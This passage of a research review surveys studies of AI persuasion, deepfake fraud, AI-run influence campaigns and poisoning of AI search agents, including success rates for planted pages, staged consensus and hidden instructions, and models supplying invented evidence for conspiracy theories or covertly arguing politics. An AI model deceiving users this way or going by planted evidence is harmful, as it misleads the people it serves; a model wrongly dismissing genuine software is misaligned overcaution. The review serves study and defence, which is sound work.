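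Most of these experiments measure opinions. A few measure actions or whether people come to believe something false, and very few measure how well people reason. An opinion can change without getting worse, so a large effect on opinions doesn't by itself show damage to anyone's judgment.

### Inside a persuasive conversation

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, describe an American who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence in the theory was 49 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue for the theory, endorsed it and supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99. In a second conversation, the model rebutted the false claims, and confidence fell to 10.

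Few people's beliefs changed that much, but the conversation followed the usual pattern. The participant writes down a belief and the reasons for it, and the researchers' software adds these to the model's instructions. The model's first reply can therefore address the participant's own reasons by presenting evidence, offering alternative explanations and pointing out flaws in the argument. The participant objects or asks a question, and the model responds with further claims. After a few rounds, the participant rates the belief again.

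An AI system's persuasiveness might come from its claims, its polite tone, the length of its replies or people's belief that machines are neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these factors one at a time. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, with an average confidence of about 82 out of 100, and had a model argue against it.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
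|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The model informs, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The participant expects a debate | 11.9 |
| The participant knows that the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| The model tries to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only preventing the model from using facts made a clear difference. It then used stories and appeals to empathy, which had little effect. The groups were too small to reliably detect differences below six or seven points, so tone and openness may still matter somewhat. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, only slightly less than others did.

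In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues replaced the dialogue with a single message that answered the participant's stated reasons. The message had about 79 per cent of the effect of the full conversation. Going back and forth seems to add to the effect, but less than the content does.

### Model size, training, prompts and personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, run by several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In these experiments, 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. They rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and the average version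 of the AI moved their rating by 9.4 points. The experiments also compared versions of the AI to identify what made some more persuasive than others.

| Change to the AI | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
| A "reward model" that picks the most persuasive reply: open models | 2.3 |
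| The same reward model: commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

A model's size mattered less than its training. By this estimate, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points, less than OpenAI gained by retraining a model of the same size. However, the estimate is based on models from May 2025 or earlier.

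The reward model in the table is a second AI model that predicts how much a reply will shift the listener's views. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the highest-scoring one. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could build a capable persuader without any large developer's permission. Training models to imitate successful conversations brought no clear gain.

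The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions. The instruction to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and shared experience.

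Personal information made little difference, despite concern about "microtargeting", the tailoring of messages to individuals. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also age, party and other details, but the gain never exceeded one point. The person's reasons can come up in the conversation anyway, which may be why supplying them in advance adds so little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

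They found no clear advantage for interaction either. In the British experiments, however, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. This may be because a conversation has room for more claims. Across all the versions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the number of checkable claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

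### Debaters, canvassers and real money

If persuasion depends on the volume of claims, an AI model should beat even a skilled human, who has to think and type. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments in persuading a total of 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, trailed the AI models by 5.9 points, and ordinary members of an online panel trailed them by 8.2.

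Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they used about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not clearly improve, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its entire lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human message length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The AI's advantage may therefore be smaller in speech, where nobody can deliver 300 words almost instantly. The experiment also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaigner might do.

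The last of the four experiments measured behaviour. Participants talked with an AI model or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Persuading people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on a website that required their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was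 among the best instructions for changing opinions but the worst of eight for winning signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

A campaign that aims to get people to act can therefore target sympathisers without trying to change their beliefs. Studies that record only opinions would miss this. However, signing a petition is a small step, and these results may not extend to actions that require more effort or risk.

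### Accuracy

Factual claims can persuade people even when they are false. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but this share tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

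The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims, and it may be avoidable. For instance, training on successful conversations made models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

People are poor at detecting false claims in conversation. In the 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

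Conversation with an AI model can weaken or strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans who were undecided about a theory and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91 per cent of the theories false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguments against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguments for it raised belief by 13.6. The standard version, with safeguards, gave similar results.

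Arguing for the truth was more effective in some respects. Arguments against a theory produced very large changes more often, moving 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent for arguments in favour. They also had much more effect on what people were prepared to publish, perhaps because people are more careful with their reputations than with their private beliefs. In a later experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against it, and rose by less than 9 points after a model argued for it.

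A one-line instruction to use only accurate arguments also helped. With it, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than without it, and argued against them about as effectively as before. In some conversations, the model gathered the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, mostly refused to promote the theories even without this instruction. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

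The safeguard worked only partly, because accurate claims can also mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by about 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The models raised it by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss a particular subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income,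 a regular government payment to everyone. It did so for eight weeks, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The other participants kept an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), about ten times the 0.034 from eight weeks of covert argument. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign would have changed it by 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

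In a separate test, the same two models were highly persuasive about basic income when people sat down to discuss it, so the gap was not due to the models' ability to persuade. Lack of exposure explains part of it. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never came across it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics after five weeks to create more openings. Among people the argument did reach, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, twice the overall figure but still less than a fifth of 0.36.

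Timing probably explains part of the difference too. Participants gave their opinions straight after the open conversation, but often weeks after a covert remark. Among people whose conversations had included an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, receiving it had an estimated effect of about 0.14. This figure is rough because membership in the group depended on what people chose to talk about.

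Most of the remaining difference is probably because the assistant only made brief remarks about basic income in these conversations, whereas it made a full argument in the open one. The passages that named basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition did not make up for this. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

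Users of the modified assistant were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary one to call it biased and to say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wanted to steer its users would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, which would make the attempt more obvious. Outsiders could also detect the attempt by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

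The experiment doesn't rule out stronger covert methods. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a developer could train a model for persuasion or feed it biased sources. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

The result also doesn't apply to every covert campaign, because a persuader can argue at length and hide only its identity. In an experiment on immigration policy from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot told some people that it was human and others that it was an AI, and it persuaded both groups equally well. The weak results of the eight-week experiment are therefore most relevant to companies that might slant their own assistants, and less reassuring about fake accounts that draw people into long political arguments.

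### The case for small effects

Intelligence agencies and political campaigns can now use persuasive models. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if the experimental findings carried over to ordinary life, the effects should be visible, but finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026) accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the models can persuade, but thinks turning this into real influence may be harder.

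One obstacle to persuasion by chatbot is getting people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and most experiments test only the second. In 2025 they found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. They estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but judged that campaigns would find it much harder to reach large numbers of people with chatbots. Models have since become better at getting people to accept a message. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 responses and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But campaigns still have to get voters to talk to a chatbot. In late September 2026, weeks before the midterm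 elections, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with the chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures from its developer that Velez and colleagues cite.

Effects also fade. In the 2025 British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The remaining effect is small, but it is a lot for one conversation of about 15 minutes.

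Strong convictions and rival messages reduce the effect further. Before the 2024 American presidential election, chatbots moved support for the candidates by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. That was more than typical advertisements achieve but well below the usual shift on policy issues. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, a correction straight after the misleading conversation left people less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start. Voters also hear from both sides, but they may not get a prompt correction from the source that misled them.

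The sceptics are right that effects of 10 or 20 points don't describe everyday use. The lack of visible results is weaker evidence for their view, because an effect of one or two points could decide a close election and still be nearly impossible to detect in the result.

### Opinion or reasoning

The policy experiments measured agreement with statements that have no correct answer. Someone who comes to support basic income may have been misled by invented statistics or may have learned something. Donations and signatures show what people did, but not how well they had thought about it.

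The conspiracy experiments come closer to measuring judgment, because most of the theories were false, so a change in belief usually made people more or less accurate. They also suggest that people were reasoning. In *Just the Facts*, evidence changed believers' views and storytelling mostly did not, and people who valued evidence more seemed to change their views more. People persuaded by a model to believe a false theory may also have been reasoning, but from false premises, like the investors who sold their Emulex shares. But a drop in belief doesn't establish better discernment, meaning the ability to believe true claims more than false ones, because a person who had begun to doubt everything would show the same drop.

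Confidence is another possible measure. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less sure of their political views for up to 21 days, but could not make them surer. This is an improvement only if they had been surer than they had reason to be, which is hard to establish on political questions.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake, first alone, then in discussion with an AI that argued for the right answer, and then alone again on new items. Discussing items with the AI improved their accuracy by 21 per cent on average. By the fourth week, however, their accuracy without it was 15.3 per cent lower than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes. The sample was small, and there was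 no comparison group without the AI, so boredom or harder items might explain some of the decline.

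## False evidence, false identities and corrupted AI answers

The investors who sold their Emulex shares in 2000 reasoned correctly from a forged press release. More careful reasoning would not have helped them much, but calling the company might have. Attackers can now supply false premises in at least three ways: impersonating someone the victim trusts, making one source look like many, and planting material on the web for an AI assistant to find and repeat.

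### Impersonation

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. It asked for help with a confidential transaction, and the employee suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video conference with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues, and was reassured enough to make 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). According to the Hong Kong police, the criminals had used existing recordings to fake everyone else on the call. The employee discovered the fraud only by contacting head office afterwards.

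A video call was a sensible way to check a suspicious message when few criminals could imitate a face. The number of people on the call may also have helped the fraud succeed, because one gang controlled what looked like several witnesses.

Imitating a voice takes less material, because cloning software can produce new sentences in someone's voice from a short recording. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, found that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time. They recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, not much better than chance. In January 2024, calls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

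A forger working in text needs only a plausible message. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested AI-written phishing on 101 volunteers in 2024. Their system searched the web for information about each person and wrote a tailored email. Of the recipients, 54 per cent clicked on the link, the same share as for emails by human experts and far more than the 12 per cent for ordinary phishing messages. Each group had only about 25 people, so the match with the experts is only approximate. When Reuters and Heiding sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in 2025, about 11 per cent clicked. Click rates depend heavily on the message and the audience, and a click does not necessarily lead to a loss. Both tests used models that are now well out of date.

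A victim can expose an impersonation by contacting the real person through a channel that the forger doesn't control, as the Arup employee eventually did. That check can't work when the person is invented, as the girlfriend in a romance scam may be. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the company's ban of a network that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia, partly through an automated chatbot.

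### Invented witnesses

An invented person can also offer false testimony, as in the Reddit experiment that Yin and Heng cite. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a forum where users post an opinion and award a point to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posted well over a thousand comments. One account claimed to be a rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and a third a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments earned points three to six times as often as human ones. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the researchers dropped their plan to publish after the outcry.

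People reasonably give weight to first-hand experience, and the forum's readers couldn't check whether it was real. But the draft doesn't separate the effect of the false life stories from the effect of the arguments. The experiment also tested commenters one at a time, so it provides little evidence about what happens when many invented people seem to agree.

### Ten copies of one report

Agreement should impress a careful reasoner. If ten people have looked into a claim separately and all reached the same answer, the claim is much more likely to be true than if only one had. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much more likely:

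odds after a report = odds before it × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often such a report appears when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose the pharmacist reads that a common blood-pressure drug damages the liver. The claim starts with a probability of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, and a website of this quality publishes such a report with probability 0.6 if the drug is harmful and 0.3 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so one report raises the odds to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2 per cent. Ten independent reports double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 99, and the pharmacist should then be about 91 per cent sure of the claim.

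Now suppose nine of the websites copied the first. The copies would have appeared whether or not the drug is harmful, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. The pharmacist should still be only 2 per cent sure that the drug is harmful, but a pharmacist who mistakes the copies for independent reports will be 91 per cent sure and may start telling patients to stop taking their tablets.

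| What the pharmacist assumes about the ten reports | Resulting confidence that the drug is harmful |
|---|---|
| They are certainly independent | 91.2% |
| There is a 1% chance that all ten come from one source | 3.9% |
| There is a 10% chance that all ten come from one source | 2.2% |
| They certainly come from one source | 2.0% |

Even a slight suspicion of copying removes nearly all the extra confidence. Ten independent websites as unreliable as these would all report harm only about six times in a thousand, even if the drug were harmful. If nine of them copy the first, all ten report harm whenever the first one does. Perfect agreement among unreliable sources therefore suggests that they share an origin.

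*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that read one another's reports. If three publishers rely on one assertion, they provide one source of evidence. Readers of honest journalism can often see the shared origin because the reports credit the same news agency or repeat its wording. Propagandists also used to repeat themselves word for word. They can now use a language model to rewrite one claim in hundreds of styles with almost no effort, which removes the easiest sign that the sources are copies.

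### Groups of AI-run accounts

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated social network to study such campaigns from beginning to end. Its main experiments have 10,000 "civilians", AI-driven characters who read, post and follow one another. The researchers ran each scenario 13 times with only the civilians and 13 times with 1,000 "operators" added, along with a hidden manager that reviews progress and adjusts the plan. The campaign has ten phases, including studying the population, designing a story, spreading it and adapting to the response. The researchers then compared the civilians' beliefs with and without operators, on a scale from 0 to 10.

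Every campaign moved beliefs in the intended direction. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose 0.13 points more than in the runs without operators, and trust in public institutions fell 0.34 points more. About half the civilians interacted with an operator.

Olejnik and colleagues stress that these figures are not forecasts. The simulation updates a civilian's belief with a formula that multiplies several numbers, including the persuasiveness of the post (as judged by another AI model) and the civilian's trust in its source. The designers chose that formula, so the size of the effect depends on their assumptions. The formula reduces the effect of a post that the civilian has already seen, but it treats a reworded version as a new post with full effect, so the simulated civilians make the pharmacist's mistake by design. The simulation is more useful for tracing which post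 reached whom and what followed, information that researchers can rarely get from a real platform.

There is some evidence of AI agents in real campaigns. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had run campaigns with minimal human involvement. Hundreds of agents, built on Chinese models that anyone can download, opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent this. The report relies on security researchers and unnamed American officials, and the campaigns they described were crude.

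A month later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, wrote that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. The two accounts can be reconciled because Schroeder and colleagues reserve the word "swarm" for groups of agents that coordinate, keep stable identities over time and adapt to the reactions they get. The officials described only agents that opened accounts, posted and coordinated their messages. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying the strategy and local knowledge and AI supplying the volume.

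Most documented campaigns fit that description. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose "sovereignty index" praised Russia and disparaged Western countries. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles OpenAI reviewed were taken from elsewhere on the internet. The campaign reached few people overall, although some of the Telegram channels involved had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a subtler use of false identities, in which accounts posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage a single real influencer to keep criticising the United States.

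Carelessness exposes many of these operations. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 websites from one AI-driven campaign and found that on 50 of them the operators had published parts of their instructions to the model along with the articles, including "Talk About Putin Positively". Better software could remove such traces, so the campaigns that researchers catch may be more careless than the ones they miss.

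In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it remains an open question whether they affect public opinion. A fake crowd, like a persuasive chatbot, can only change minds if people notice it.

### Planting pages for AI assistants

An attacker who can't attract human readers may still reach an AI assistant. Many assistants answer a question by searching the web, reading a few of the results and summarising them. The user sees a single fluent answer and may never look at its sources. In March 2026, the makers of a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published false expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials for it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence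 Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the case.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 AI models for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one or more of the top search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. The share of attacks in which the model recommended that product or service ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and varied widely between kinds of attack.

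| Planted material | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the AI | 0.3% |
| A false search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| False facts hidden in a page's code | 2.4% |
| One page that posed as an authoritative institution | 14.2% |
| Three sources that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A false authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

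Models have learned to ignore hidden commands, but they are much worse at recognising false evidence. They also treat agreement between sources much as the pharmacist did. On Gemini 3 Flash, attacks using one false source from a staged consensus succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for two distinct sources and 77 per cent for three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference. The model evidently discounted obvious copies but counted false sources as independent if they looked different.

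Attacks that failed could still affect the answer. Where the planted pages cited one another, 15 per cent of the answers that did not recommend the product still moved substantially towards the attacker's goal. However, Chen and colleagues placed the false pages directly among the top results. A real attacker has to get them there, so these rates do not measure the chance that an attack will succeed on the open web.

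Bi and colleagues tested more capable research agents, which could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open. They mixed 770 pages about invented brands into a collection of about 72,000 real pages and asked ten agents for product recommendations. When an agent came across the false pages, it endorsed an invented brand in 26.6 to 69.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on how well the pages supported their claims. The average across the ten models was about 43 per cent when the pages made bare assertions and about 51 per cent when ratings, certificates and user feedback appeared to support them.

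Under ordinary instructions, the agents sought and found independent evidence about the suspicious brand in only about 2 per cent of cases. When Bi and colleagues warned them about planted content, the share rose to about 17 per cent and fewer agents endorsed the brands. But the warned agents still endorsed 28.6 per cent of the brands supported only by bare assertions and 38.6 per cent of those with apparent corroboration, although they checked both kinds equally often.

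Anthropic's models performed very differently in the two experiments. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the first, but the later Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed invented brands in 30 to 52 per cent of exposed cases in the second. Bi and colleagues counted even lukewarm endorsements such as "worth considering", and the two experiments used different products, pages and search tools. A model's score in one test is therefore a poor guide to its general safety.

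AI agents can also appear to resist corrupted data when they have only avoided it by luck. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI research agents carried out analyses for which somebody had published a corrupted dataset. The corruption fully or partly affected the results in 59 per cent of 450 runs. Agents told to be critical did better, but largely because they downloaded the dataset less often; they were not much better at recognising that it was false.

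Removing the original falsehood may not be enough either. Boots had AI agents write reports that drew on one another's work, then issued corrections. When the correction named the later reports that depended on the false one, the agents repaired 36 of 63. When the same agents received the correction without those names, they repaired only 16.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planted content is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Kremlin-aligned material. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. NewsGuard suggested that Russia was "grooming" AI models by flooding the web with material for them to absorb.

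Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions, had used obscure ones and had counted answers in which the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test, four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 questions based on Kremlin claims. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported the claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually while doubting or rebutting it. Nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, in reply to narrow questions that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the cause was a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published so little that the chatbot uses whatever it finds.

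In later studies, too, the results depended heavily on the choice of question. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested models on topics that only Kremlin-aligned sites had covered, such as Russia's supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the contested claims in about 70 per cent of their answers. Claude added a caveat or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of those cases, and Mistral in 20 per cent.

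At the other extreme, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reports nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models to 6,000 questions about Ukraine. Fewer than 10 per cent agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Russian propaganda, and the share was lower still for ordinary questions about the war. The British think tank Demos used claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions and got a result between these extremes. About one in six of the 3,000 answers it collected supported or amplified the claims, and 52 per cent rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

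Data voids don't fully explain why AI answers cite sources linked to hostile states. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for NATO's communications research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. They appeared most often on subjects with plenty of coverage. The Pravda network supplied only 1 per cent of these citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the rest. The answers were generally factual but seldom identified a source as belonging to a state. Exposure to these sources did not rise before the vote, though it might have if somebody had been targeting the election.

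The fear that the Pravda network has corrupted chatbots in general therefore looks exaggerated. The narrower danger is real, because an attacker can invent an event that no reliable outlet has reason to report and then be the only source on it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially, so their explanation doesn't rule out manipulation. Planted pages may also spread by other routes. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. A reader who finds the same claim in a chatbot's answer, on Wikipedia and on X may think that independent sources have confirmed it.

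### One assistant, many users

Human advisers also make mistakes, but different advisers tend to make different ones. Suppose a town has eleven pharmacists, each of whom misjudges one claim in five, independently of the others. If they compare answers and follow the majority, they go wrong only when at least six are wrong about the same claim, which happens about 1.2 per cent of the time.

Now suppose they all ask the same AI assistant and accept its answer, which is wrong only one time in twenty. Each pharmacist is right more often than before, but all eleven are now wrong at the same time, so the majority errs 5 per cent of the time, about four times as often as before. They can no longer catch errors by comparing notes. Somebody who consulted all eleven would also hear eleven confident answers and might not realise that they came from one source.

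An attacker makes this worse by choosing the direction of the error. Honest mistakes about a drug might exaggerate or understate its danger and partly cancel out across a population, but a planted page pushes everyone the same way. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents used for security work, points out that a single poisoned document can affect every agent that retrieves it, across many users and sessions.

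The Latvian figures suggest that people who ask in Russian encounter errors that Latvian speakers mostly avoid, so the two groups could come to different views of the same election while using the same assistant. An assistant can also give different answers to the same question. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, the answers ranged from finding no evidence of it to presenting it as fact. Most of the chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested were more consistent, with answers that differed on whether to support a false claim in only 3 to 4 per cent of cases.

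### Dismissing genuine evidence

People who know about forgeries can also make the opposite mistake and reject real evidence. Suppose voters think there is a 10 per cent chance that an official takes bribes, and then a video appears of the official taking one. If the official is guilty, genuine footage has a 50 per cent chance of surfacing. If the official is innocent, only a forgery could show a bribe. When forgery is so difficult that a forged video has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, voters should be about 98 per cent sure of the official's guilt after seeing the video. When that chance is 1 in 10, they should be only about 38 per cent sure.

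Some doubt is therefore reasonable where convincing forgeries are common. It becomes a mistake when people overestimate how common they are. A guilty official benefits from that mistake and so has reason to encourage it. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". In 2023, during a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that they could not vouch for recorded statements by Elon Musk because he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and rejected it.

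In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. More than 15,000 Americans learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read the politician's false denial. The denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but it made little difference when they had watched a video of it. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI-generated video was widely available, so false denials may now work better against video.

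AI assistants can also make this mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted recommendation in the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, but it also dismissed OpenClaw, a genuine program, or its add-ons in its answers to eight of ten questions with no planted material. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly, but it recommended an invented add-on every time the researchers planted false pages about it.

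Warnings about disinformation can contribute to the problem. Alyukov and colleagues cite research which found that alarm about it can lower trust in the media and make people more sceptical of credible reports. The pharmacist could make the same mistake by always allowing a 10 per cent chance that ten reports share one source. Ten independent warnings about a dangerous drug would then be hardly more convincing than one.

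## How reasoning weakens without an attacker

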